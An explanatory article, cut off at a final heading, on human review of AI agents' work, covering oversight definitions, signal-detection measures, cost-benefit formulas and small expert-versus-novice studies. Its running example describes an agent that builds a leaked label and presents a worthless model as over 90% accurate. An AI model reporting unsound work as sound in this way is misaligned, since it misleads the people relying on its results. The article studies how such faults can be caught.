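# Human review of AI work: how much depends on the reviewer's expertise, and when to leave the work unreviewed

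## What does it mean to review AI work?

Human review of AI work means that a person looks at what an AI system has produced, such as a draft contract or a medical report, before anyone relies on it. It is one part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law require it. On this definition, having somebody present is not enough for oversight to work, because it must make harm rarer or milder.

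People spend more of their working time on review now that they hand whole jobs to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reports that in programming, people put more of their effort into stating what the software must do, checking it, and judging whether it is safe to release.

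### One analysis, from request to use

Suppose a product manager wants to know which of a company's employees are likely to quit. The manager gives an agent a dataset of workplace activity and a short request to build a model that predicts who will leave. The agent returns a notebook, a document that mixes code, charts and explanation. The notebook looks finished, and in it the agent reports that the model is right more than 90% of the time. The manager forwards it to the personnel department, which starts planning around the predictions.

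The notebook is worthless because the dataset never recorded who left. To have something to predict, the agent built a "left the company" label from the activity figures, then used the same figures to predict that label. This guaranteed high accuracy, but that accuracy isn't evidence that the model can predict real departures. Data scientists call this fault label leakage. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) used a real hiring exercise with this gap in its data, and noticed while preparing it that an agent given only the written brief makes the same mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent defect" for a fault that passes the available checks, so that no error message or failed test prompts anyone to look harder.

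A person can step in before, during or after the work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, name what people do at each point.

A person can do two things before the work starts. A priori control means setting limits and standing instructions before handing over any task, such as a list of files the agent may never delete. Co-planning means settling the goals and approach for a particular task with the agent. One sentence of co-planning might have prevented the problem in the notebook: "Use recorded departures as the outcome, and stop if the data contain none."

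A person can monitor an agent in real time by watching its log of actions or its written reasoning, and pause it when it goes wrong. Anyone who saw the agent constructing the label, and understood what that meant, could have stopped it then.

In post hoc review, a person checks the work after the AI has finished it. For example, a data scientist opens the notebook, reads how the code builds the label, and either fixes the code or sends it back.

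The word "after" hides a distinction that matters a good deal. Some time passes between the moment the agent finishes and the moment the personnel department acts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), treats the time before an output takes effect as the critical window, because a person can still prevent the harm. Once the department has acted on the predictions, a reviewer can only find out what went wrong and try to limit the damage. (The EDPS files this kind of check under "real-time" oversight, although the system may already have finished its work. Terms in this field vary a lot between authors.)

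In practice, the points also affect each other. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, adapted an older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots into seven stages for coding agents: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update assets (reusable instructions). A data scientist who finds the leaked label can correct just this notebook or turn the correction into a standing rule for every later one.

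### Output review, unsupervised deployment and expert specification

In output review, a person examines finished AI work and accepts, corrects or rejects it before it takes effect. In the example, a data scientist reads the notebook before it goes to the personnel department.

Unsupervised deployment means that AI work takes effect without a person examining it first. The notebook goes straight from the agent to the department. Deployment is still unsupervised if someone audits a batch of notebooks at the end of the year, because the term covers only what happens before the work takes effect.

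Under expert specification, experts set requirements for the result before the work starts, and a person or, more often, a machine then checks the result against them. The data scientist might require that the outcome come from recorded departures, that no column feed both the outcome and the predictors, and that the model predict well for employees whose records were not used to build it. A script can test much of this without anyone opening the notebook.

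All three approaches can involve equally skilled experts, but they use that expertise at different stages. In output review, an expert checks each item after the work is done. In expert specification, an expert states the requirements at the start, and one statement can serve for a thousand notebooks if the expert thought of the right requirements. In unsupervised deployment, an expert contributes, if at all, to the earlier decision to trust the agent with this kind of task.

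Other writers classify human oversight by how closely the person is involved with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual three categories: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and handles exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and looks at overall performance. Output review puts a person in the loop, while expert specification is closer to the role of a human over the loop. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) rank agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An observer can only monitor, according to the summary in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. Feng and colleagues list as an open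 problem how to keep approvers from losing attention and giving meaningless approvals. Output review has the same problem, since a click on "accept" looks the same in the records whether or not anyone read the work.

An organisation can combine these approaches. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an arrangement in which experts evaluate AI answers before deployment, and the organisation uses their verdicts to establish which release rule meets its quality requirement. After that, answers that an automated verifier accepts can be released without individual review. For the notebooks, a simpler combination would be to have a script check them against the data scientist's requirements and a person read only those with suspiciously high accuracy.

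### Telling good work from bad

Output review can only help if the reviewer can tell correct work from faulty work. Call this ability discriminating power. Measuring it takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Imagine 100 notebooks, of which 20 contain a serious fault, and a capable data scientist who reviews them all:

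| | 20 faulty notebooks | 80 correct notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags | 16 (hits) | 8 (false alarms) |
| Reviewer accepts | 4 (misses) | 72 (correct acceptances) |

The hit rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. One in five notebooks was faulty before the review, compared with about one in nineteen of the 76 that this reviewer accepts.

Suppose another reviewer flags 30% of notebooks regardless of whether they are faulty, perhaps because that seems like a respectable amount of criticism. This reviewer flags 6 of the 20 faulty notebooks and 24 of the 80 correct ones. Of the 70 accepted notebooks, 14 are faulty, which is one in five, the same share as before the review. Flagging notebooks at random would have worked as well, and flagging all or none of them would be just as uninformative. Yet the reviewer can truthfully report catching six serious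 faults, and nobody who sees only that report will suspect a problem.

A high hit rate alone doesn't prove skill. Neither does high overall accuracy, because someone who accepts all 100 notebooks unread is right 80% of the time. A common measure subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives 70 percentage points for the data scientist and zero for the reviewer who flags 30% of the notebooks.

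Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, to the review of AI outputs. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person detects errors, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports one on given evidence. Suppose the data scientist hears that someone will lose their job over the next missed fault, and becomes much stricter, flagging 19 of the 20 faulty notebooks but also 25 of the 80 correct ones. The hit rate has risen from 80% to 95%, but that alone doesn't show whether the reviewer has become better at detecting errors or only readier to report them.

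The theory's standard measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For the original reviewer, *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. For the stricter one, it is 1.64 + 0.49 = 2.13. The stricter reviewer therefore distinguishes faulty items from correct ones about equally well, but flags items on weaker evidence. This assumes that the evidence from faulty and correct items follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not hold for real work. The simple difference between the two rates, however, falls from 70 percentage points to 64. Any single number depends on a convention for combining the rates, so it is best to report both rates.

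Filling in the table requires ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome used to score a judgement. For the quitting model, one could wait a year and see who left, but often the answer comes too late or never. Researchers get around this with planted errors, which they add to the work themselves to measure how often reviewers find them.

Discriminating power is also different from the ability to recognise that an AI wrote a text. That ability has its own two-by-two table, with human-written and AI-written items in the columns, and a person could score perfectly on one table and at chance on the other. In the example, everybody knows that an agent wrote the notebook, but that doesn't help anyone find the leaked label. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) separates the two by design, by having statistically trained reviewers look for major errors in data analyses without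 knowing that an AI agent had produced the analyses.

### What else a reviewer needs

A data scientist who is excellent at telling good work from bad may still let the notebook through, for reasons that have little to do with data science. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power (the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through) and fitting intentions (roughly, wanting to reduce the risk). Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the task.

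In an office, these conditions correspond to authority, information, time and motive, though not one to one. Time pressure, for example, mostly reduces epistemic access, but it also takes away causal power if the reviewer has only a moment to reject an output.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes cases in which one or another of these conditions was missing. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, staff were supposed to validate the notices. Many processed them without proper review, and better-informed staff would not have solved this problem,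 because management's targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

Reviewers can also lose motive and attention without any pressure from above. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to attend to something else. Dissanayake and colleagues describe the resulting state, in which people keep prompting and approving but barely evaluate the substance of the work.

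Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition. They treat domain expertise as something that helps a person meet its conditions, above all epistemic access. For example, a physician experienced with a disease can better tell when a system's diagnosis is wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the oversight role usually goes either to domain experts or to oversight experts, who are trained to spot AI failures.

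Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three requirements, which show what expertise contributes. The relevant clues must be available, the person must notice them, and the person must interpret them correctly. If the product manager forwards only the charts, the clue is unavailable. If the code is there but a tired reviewer scrolls past it, the reviewer has failed to notice the clue. A reviewer may also read the line that builds the label and see nothing wrong with it, which is a failure of interpretation. More time and a better screen layout would help with the first two problems but would do very little for the third.

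### Preventing failures and examining them afterwards

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that people use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They use "control" for operational measures taken before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or takes place after the event, and it often serves to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid future ones. They add that oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to some act of control.

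Output review can be either oversight or control, depending on what counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood discuss a factory where a person inspects what an automated production line makes. If the system is only the machinery, the inspector examines its products after the fact, which is oversight. If the system includes the inspector, the inspector stops faulty goods before they leave it, which is a form of control. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice of definition to management but insist that it has practical consequences. For the notebooks, it seems more useful to include the reviewer in the system, because the company then remains responsible for what reaches the personnel department even after the reviewer signs off.

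On either view, review depends on detecting failures. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation rates as a rough measure for organisations that have nothing better. If reviewers look at half the notebooks, catch 80% of the faults in those, and get 90% of the caught faults fixed, they remove 36% of all faults. The formula ignores false alarms, so it overrates a reviewer who flags everything, but it does show that greater coverage doesn't help if reviewers detect nothing.

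They also separate two reasons why a reviewer may miss a fault, which are fallibility and lacking the understanding needed to find that type of fault at all. Further review helps only with fallibility. A second data scientist will catch some of the leaked labels that a tired colleague overlooked in a notebook, but five product managers who don't know what label leakage is will all approve the notebook.

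An organisation whose reviewers can no longer tell good work from bad can keep the review anyway, because a signature is reassuring or because the law requires a human reviewer. It can also look for better reviewers, if there are any. If it finds none, its two main options are to let the AI's work take effect unreviewed or to have experts state in advance what requirements the work must meet. The choice depends first on whether the reviewers really have lost the ability to judge the work, and then partly on the value of catching a fault, in money or avoided harm.

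## When is a review worth its cost?

A review is worth doing when the harm it prevents by catching faults outweighs the reviewer's time and the delay to good work combined. Once all three are measured in the same unit, such as hours or money, the comparison is simple arithmetic.

### The value of reviewing one item

Suppose an AI system gets a share *p* of its items wrong, and a reviewer has hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*. A missed error causes a loss *L*, a false alarm costs *c*, and the review itself costs *r* whatever the reviewer decides. Compared with letting the item take effect unread, the average value of reviewing it is

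*V* = *p*·*h*·*L* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*c* − *r*

The item is faulty with probability *p*, and the reviewer then catches the fault with probability *h*, so the review saves *L* in a fraction *p*·*h* of cases. The item is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and the reviewer then flags it anyway with probability *f*, which wastes *c*. Missed faults and correct acceptances turn out as they would have without a review, so they can be left out of the calculation.

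In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 notebooks are faulty, and the data scientist catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. Reading a notebook takes half an hour (*r* = 0.5), sending back a correct one wastes two hours (*c* = 2), and acting on a faulty one wastes ten (*L* = 10). The data scientist catches 16 faulty notebooks, which saves 160 hours. Reading all 100 takes 50 hours, and the 8 false alarms waste another 16, so the company saves a net 94 hours, or 0.94 hours per notebook.

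A novice with a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 30% would catch 8 faults in the same pile, saving 80 hours, but would lose 48 hours to 24 false alarms and 50 to reading. The company would end up 18 hours worse off than with no review (−0.18 hours per notebook). Both pairs of rates are illustrative, and real ones have to come from tests of real reviewers.

The formula optimistically assumes that flagging an error fully averts it. In practice somebody has to fix the error, and the fix may fail. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates case reviews in the American food-assistance programme and varies how often a reviewer corrects a real error flagged by the AI. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target at a correction rate of 60%, and 21 did at 100%. With ordinary reviews added, the counts were 24 and 27.

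Multiplying *h* by the share of caught errors that somebody fixes allows for this. With 80% fixed, the data scientist's review is worth 0.62 per notebook, and with 60% fixed it is worth 0.30. Below about 41%, its value is negative. If repairs also take time, *L* should be the loss avoided minus the cost of the repair. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight can introduce errors, and a reviewer who changes something that was right may do more damage than *c* allows for.

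### What happens when the AI improves

Suppose a better agent lowers the share of faulty notebooks to 2%, while the reviewers' skill stays the same. The table gives the value of a review in hours per notebook, and adds a perfect reviewer who catches every fault and never raises a false alarm.

| AI's error rate | Loss from a missed error | Expert | Novice | Perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
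| 20% | 10 | 0.94 | −0.18 | 1.50 |
| 2% | 10 | −0.54 | −1.01 | −0.30 |
| 2% | 100 | 0.90 | −0.29 | 1.50 |

In the middle row, even the perfect reviewer spends more time than the review saves, because reading a notebook takes half an hour and leaving it unread has an expected loss of only 0.2 hours (2% of 10). Training the reviewers therefore can't make review worthwhile, but faster review might. Higher stakes would also help: raising the loss to 100 hours brings the expert's net saving back to 0.90 hours, though the novice's stays negative at −0.29.

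Setting *V* to zero gives the error rate at which a review breaks even, (*f*·*c* + *r*) / (*h*·*L* + *f*·*c*). With a loss of 10 hours, an expert's review is worthwhile if the AI gets more than about 8.5% of notebooks wrong, and a novice's if it gets more than 24% wrong. With a loss of 100 hours, the break-even rates are about 0.9% and 2.7%. Between the two break-even rates, only the expert's review is worthwhile, and that range depends on the size of the loss.

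It is tempting to blame all this on the price of the reviewer's time. But suppose the review is free. Then *V* is positive only if

*h*/*f* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*)·(*c*/*L*)

The left side measures the reviewer's skill, and the right side depends only on the AI and the stakes. As the AI improves, correct items outnumber faulty ones by more, so there are more chances for a false alarm per fault caught. The right side therefore grows, and a reviewer of constant skill becomes less valuable. With a loss of 10 hours, the right side is 0.8 at an error rate of 20% and 9.8 at 2%. The expert's ratio is 8 at both error rates, so the expert's review is well above the threshold at 20% but below it at 2%, where it loses about 0.04 hours per notebook even before counting the expert's time.

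A reviewer can meet this condition without any skill. Someone who flags notebooks at random has a ratio of exactly 1, which is enough to pass when the error rate is 20%, because sending back every notebook unread would then save an average of 0.40 hours per notebook (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2) compared with accepting them all. A reviewer therefore has to do better than both accepting everything and rejecting everything, since neither requires any reading. The novice's judgement saves 0.32 hours per notebook before subtracting the time spent reading, which is less than rejecting everything would save.

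The company is still better off with better AI. Losses and reviewing time average 1.06 hours per notebook with the weaker agent and the expert reviewer, but 0.2 hours with the better agent and no reviewer. Review loses its value with the better agent because there is less left to catch.

### Where the reviewer should draw the line

So far the expert has kept the same two rates whatever the AI's quality. But a data scientist who knows that almost every notebook is now correct should want stronger evidence before sending one back.

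In signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues apply to human oversight, this is a case where the reviewer's sensitivity stays the same while the response bias changes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the theory to calculate the best threshold for people who work alongside an automated detector, based on how common the signal is and a ratio of costs and benefits. For AI review, the rule is to flag an item when its evidence is at least ((1 − *p*)/*p*)·(*c*/*L*) times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a correct one.

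This is the same quantity as the right side of the free-review condition, because both come from asking whether a flag is worth raising. In the condition, the question applies to all of a reviewer's flags together, while in the threshold rule it applies to the weakest flag the reviewer would raise.

These figures assume two bell curves of equal width and the expert's *d′* of 2.12. At an error rate of 20% and a loss of 10 hours, the expert should flag work somewhat more readily than before, with a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. This raises the value of the review from 0.94 to 0.99. At an error rate of 2%, the expert should be far more reluctant to flag anything, which lowers the hit rate to 49% and the false-alarm rate to 1.6%. The value of the review then rises from −0.54 to −0.43. Without counting the time spent reading, the review goes from slightly harmful to slightly useful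 (0.07).

Apart from the time spent, an expert who sets the threshold well never does worse than accepting everything. But when the AI improves tenfold and the stakes stay the same, the expert should let about half of the remaining faults through. A manager who tracked only the hit rate would see it fall from 88% to 49% and wrongly conclude that the reviewer had stopped paying attention.

A better threshold helps the novice much less, because the novice's sensitivity is low (*d′* = 0.27). At an error rate of 20% and a loss of 10 hours, the novice's best policy is to flag more than three quarters of the work, and the review is still worth slightly less than zero (−0.04). At 2% and a loss of 100 hours, it is worth −0.27. At 2% and a loss of 10 hours, the novice should never flag anything, so there is no reason to review the work.

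The threshold also has to reflect the right costs. Gaube and colleagues note that the perceived costs of errors and interventions shape how people interpret the evidence. A reviewer will flag too much if they are blamed for every missed fault but never hear about the delays that flagging causes, and too little if colleagues complain about each returned notebook.

Readers who compare studies should check what each one counts as a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct AI advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice, both counted only where the person had first disagreed with the AI. On that scale, the expert's 80% and 10% would become a false-alarm rate of 20% and a hit rate of 90%, but *d′* would be the same. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues also use signal detection in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), but to score job candidates on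 how well they check an AI's work.

### How much time to spend on a check

Reviewers can usually raise their hit rate, *h*, by looking longer, but this also raises the cost of the review, *r*. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how much review is worth the cost.

Lijo uses search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, to work out when checking is worthwhile. Lijo assumes that each extra minute spent checking a faulty draft cuts the chance of still having missed the fault by the same proportion, and that there are no false alarms. In Lijo's example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, while a missed fault leads to 600 minutes of lost time later. Checking then takes more time than it saves, on average, if the AI's error rate is below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

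Above that threshold, the best checking time is five minutes multiplied by the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by 0.85%. That is about 16 minutes per draft when the AI is wrong 20% of the time and about 4 minutes when it is wrong 2% of the time. At both error rates, faults slip through in about 0.85% of all drafts, because the worker with the better AI spends less time checking. A better AI therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce the share of drafts with missed faults until it is good enough to go unchecked. This exact result depends on the assumed search curve. With other curves the share of missed faults varies, but Lijo still finds that people who trust the AI too much check less and miss at least as many faults.

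Overestimating the AI's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. Suppose the AI's error rate is well above the threshold, but the worker believes it is ten times lower than it is. The worker saves about 12 minutes of working time but loses about 33 minutes overall once the extra faults are counted. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo also calculates that, to justify giving up checking, somebody has to check 352 drafts of that kind and find no faults, which gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%.

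Lijo tested some of this on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked one-page financial briefs written by another Claude model. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5%. When told that the rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four briefs, but when told it was 10% or more, it checked every figure every time. When the true rate was 30% but the instructions put it at 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. None got through when it was told the true rate. This is one model following the time estimates in its prompt, and Lijo draws no conclusion about people from it. But the test does show that a wrong belief about *p* can undo a review even when the reviewer is capable, since this one corrected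 the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it.

### When the worker decides how hard to check

Even an organisation that has calculated the ideal amount of checking may not get it, because the person who does the checking bears only a small part of the loss from errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a fully rational worker in this position.

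The worker has one task and chooses *d*, the probability of handing it to the AI, and *s*, the effort (between 0 and 1) spent checking the AI's output. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand. Workers differ in checking reliability, α, which determines how many errors a given effort uncovers, and in execution efficiency, β, which determines how much effort they need to do the task unaided. Before AI, only β mattered because there was nothing to check.

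Let *w* be the probability that the worker succeeds by hand, *a* the probability that the AI succeeds, and φ(*s*) the probability of detecting an AI error with effort *s*. The task then succeeds with probability

(1 − *d*)·*w* + *d*·*a* + *d*·(1 − *a*)·φ(*s*)·*w*

The three terms cover work that the worker does by hand, AI work that was right to begin with, and AI errors that the worker catches and repairs. The final *w* is needed because a caught error leads only to a second attempt, which can also fail. Huang and colleagues therefore don't assume that a flagged error is fully averted.

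In the default example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. Doing the task by hand subtracts 5·(1 − β) from the worker's payoff, checking subtracts *s*, and using the AI subtracts nothing. The detection probability is φ(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*), so more checking effort always raises it, but by less and less.

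The worker's gain from checking is then (1 − *a*)·φ(*s*)·(14*w* − 5·(1 − β)) − *s*. This is the value-of-review formula again, with *p* = 1 − *a*, *h* = φ(*s*), *f* = 0 and *r* = *s*. The loss *L* is now 14*w* − 5·(1 − β), the value of a second attempt to the worker minus the effort of making it.

A rational worker ends up in one of three regimes:

- Work by hand, if the worker is efficient enough not to want the AI's help and too weak at checking to make delegation safe.
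- Unchecked delegation, if doing the task is a burden and checking finds too little to be worth the effort.
- Checked delegation, in all other cases.

In the basic model, the worker's payoff is linear in *d*, so the best choice is either to always delegate or to never delegate, and a tiny difference in ability can change which is better.

For a worker with β = 0.5, doing the task by hand costs 2.5 units. Leaving it to the AI unchecked saves that cost and gives up only 1.4 in expected success (14 × 0.10), so this worker always delegates. The first small amount of checking effort costs 1 per unit and brings in 5.6α, so checking is worthwhile only if α exceeds about 0.18.

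A worker with β = 0.8 can do the task by hand for 1 unit. Delegating without checking would save that unit but lose 1.4, so delegation is attractive only if the worker is good at checking. When α rises past about 0.35, the worker switches from doing everything by hand to delegating everything with a checking effort of about 0.75, and the success rate falls from 75% to about 74%.

The employer has more at stake. In the default example success rather than failure is worth 26 units to the employer, who feels only 30% of the worker's effort. Here is how four workers fare when the AI arrives, recalculated from the model's formulas:

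| Worker | What the worker does | Success | Employer's payoff before and after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, α = 0.10 | Delegates, checks nothing | 65% | 6.75 → 4.90 |
| β = 0.5, α = 0.50 | Delegates, checking effort 0.67 | 76% | 6.75 → 7.34 |
| β = 0.8, α = 0.34 | Works by hand | 75% | 7.20 → 7.20 |
| β = 0.8, α = 0.36 | Delegates, checking effort 0.76 | 74% | 7.20 → 7.05 |

In the last two rows, the worker who is slightly better at checking delivers slightly worse work, because the extra skill makes delegation attractive without making its results good. At β = 0.8 this happens only in a narrow band, and by an α of about 0.39 the employer is back to the pre-AI level. At β = 0.5 the losses extend further. Between an α of 0.18 and about 0.37, the worker checks, which is sensible for the worker, but the employer still loses, and an audit that confirmed only that checking takes place would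 miss the problem.

### Why better AI can lower the quality of the work

If the efficient worker (β = 0.8) is instead poor at checking (α = 0.1), raising the AI's success rate from 65% to 70% lowers the employer's payoff from 7.2 to 6.2. Before the upgrade, this worker does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. After it, delegating without checking saves 1 unit of effort and gives up only 0.7 in expected success, so the worker delegates everything and checks nothing, and the success rate falls to 70%.

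Although the AI has improved by five percentage points, the delivered work has got worse by five. For this worker, the bad range runs from an AI success rate of about 68%, where unchecked delegation becomes attractive, to about 74%, where the employer starts to get better results than without AI. Wrongly believing that the AI has improved does even more damage. If the worker believes the AI's success rate is 70% when it is really 65%, they make the same switch to unchecked delegation, and the success rate of the delivered work falls to 65%.

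The worker gives a loss of success a weight of 14 and effort a weight of 1, while the employer gives them weights of 26 and 0.3. If their stakes were the same, access to AI could never lower the employer's payoff, because the worker would delegate only when doing so served both. Huang and colleagues show that the work can deteriorate without laziness, bias or any lapse of judgement, which is the main difference from automation bias. Warning people about overreliance would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

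Some evidence suggests that real people respond similarly. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI recommendations of different quality for assessing job applications. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, who put in more effort, spent longer on the résumés and were less likely to choose the recommended candidate automatically. Experienced recruiters drove the effect. The pattern fits the model, but recruiters simply overestimating the better AI would also explain it.

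Athey, Bryan and Gans reach a related result from the employer's side in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An employer who wants a person to put effort into learning about the options becomes more likely to leave the decision to that person and to invest less in the AI's reliability. Deliberately buying worse AI seems an odd remedy for most offices, and they would lose whatever the better system would have done well.

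Huang and colleagues look at gentler measures. If the employer pays a small reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort, the worker with β = 0.5 starts to check at an α of about 0.14 instead of 0.18. This works only if the employer can observe real effort. Giving the worker a larger share of the benefit from success has mixed results, because the employer gives up part of its own benefit and some workers hardly change what they do. Training also helps, and in most of the default example it is cheaper to raise a worker's α than their β, assuming both cost the same per unit.

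### What the model leaves out

The model has no false alarms, meaning that a worker who checks never rejects a correct answer, so checking can waste effort but can't spoil good work. Real reviewers do reject correct output, and in this setting the worker would then redo the task, which takes effort and succeeds only 75% of the time. If the worker at the switching point wrongly rejected 10% of the AI's correct answers and otherwise behaved the same, success would fall by a further 1.6 percentage points, from about 74% to 72.5%. The default example therefore overstates the benefit of checking, especially for weak checkers, who had the higher false-alarm rate in the notebook example.

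The model also covers only one worker and one task at a time. In the model, abilities are fixed, so nobody gets better at checking with practice or worse at the work itself without practice. Errors don't spread from one task to the next, and the only losses included are the worker's and the employer's, which leaves out harm to outsiders.

The abrupt jump between working by hand and delegating everything comes from the straight-line payoff. When Huang and colleagues add a small penalty that rises with the share of work delegated, some workers delegate only part of it and the change becomes gradual. The region in which the employer loses remains, as it does when tasks vary in difficulty and when repairing an error is easier than starting over. A tight limit on the worker's time makes that region larger, because some people who would rather do the task by hand no longer can.

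Huang and colleagues apply the model to data from a radiology experiment in which clinicians read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. They examine one clinician and 38 cases, counting a case as a success only if the reading matches the expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with AI in 39.5%. They use these rates and the recorded times to infer a detection probability of 9.3%, an α of 0.108 and a β of 0.342, and conclude that this clinician would do best working without AI.

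The exercise maps data to parameters and does not test the theory. Huang and colleagues say that it does not validate their causal claims. They infer the clinician's stakes by assuming that the clinician already checks optimally, which is part of what a test would have to establish, and they choose the employer's stakes themselves. They also drop the cases in which the clinician seemed to override a correct AI answer, 4.9% of the total, because their model does not allow for such cases. Out of 38 cases, the AI alone got 14 right and the clinician with AI got 15, so the estimate of this clinician's ability to catch AI errors depends on a single X-ray case.

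## How well do experts and novices catch AI errors?

The experiments that compare experts with novices are small, and their results differ. Experienced radiologists reject wrong AI advice far more often than beginners do. But when professionals did a whole data-science job with an AI agent, most of the experts who built a model let through the same serious fault that the novices did.

### A fault that most experts missed

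Ma and colleagues recruited 20 employees of a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to build the quitting model from the earlier example, using GitHub Copilot's agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Job applicants at the company had several days to do the same exercise without AI. The participants rated their own experience and confidence in seven data-science skills, and Ma and colleagues split them at the widest gap in the scores into eight experts and 12 novices. The experts were all five data scientists, two product managers and one software engineer.

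Everyone could read in the brief that the data did not record who had left, so somebody had to make up a label. Suppose the agent marks employees as having left if they work long evenings and attend few meetings. A model given evening work and meetings as inputs will then reproduce the agent's rule almost perfectly, and its accuracy will have nothing to do with who really quits. Some agents first combine such figures into a "risk score" and remove the score from the inputs, but this doesn't help if the figures themselves remain. One sound alternative is to build the label from a later week than the inputs, and to warn readers that a model of simulated departures can't be trusted until somebody tests it on real ones.

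Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of the models had this fault, and none of the 11 participants who trained them noticed it. The fault appeared in four of the six experts' models (67%) and seven of the nine novices' models (78%). If one more expert's model had been faulty, the experts would have had the higher rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that expertise protects people from this fault, but with so few participants it can't rule out a large benefit either.

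Only two participants, both data scientists, noticed the circular reasoning or deliberately avoided it. Two novices also had models without it, but no novice recognised the problem. A sound notebook is therefore weak evidence that the person who submitted it could have caught a faulty one.

Expertise made more difference to how well people understood what they had made. Ma and colleagues asked participants about the model, its inputs, the missing label and the leak. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Four of seven experts could explain which variables their model used, compared with one of ten novices. Yet three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them never applied their knowledge to the notebook, because they handed the work to several subagents, chose not to look at the intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reading the result.

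Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce invalid work. The evidence that they finished more is fairly strong. The 13 people who left the implementation to the agent completed an average of 68% of what the brief required, while the six who steered it by hand completed 27%. The evidence on validity is weaker, because the average scores were 52% for the first group and 62% for the second, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. The time limit also matters, since a careful data scientist with a whole day might well have finished the task and got it right.

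Half of the novices delivered a complete working pipeline, compared with two of the eight experts, so a manager who judged the notebooks by how finished they looked would have preferred the novices' work. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in their results, but those results were no more complete or valid. Two participants asked AI to check their work, one by having agents criticise each other and the other by asking whether the notebook met the requirements. Both notebooks were 100% complete, but neither participant caught the leak. Another novice kept reading but admitted, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues."

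These results come from one company, one task and one agent, and the participants rated their own expertise. Ma and colleagues offer the results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

### Which faults people notice

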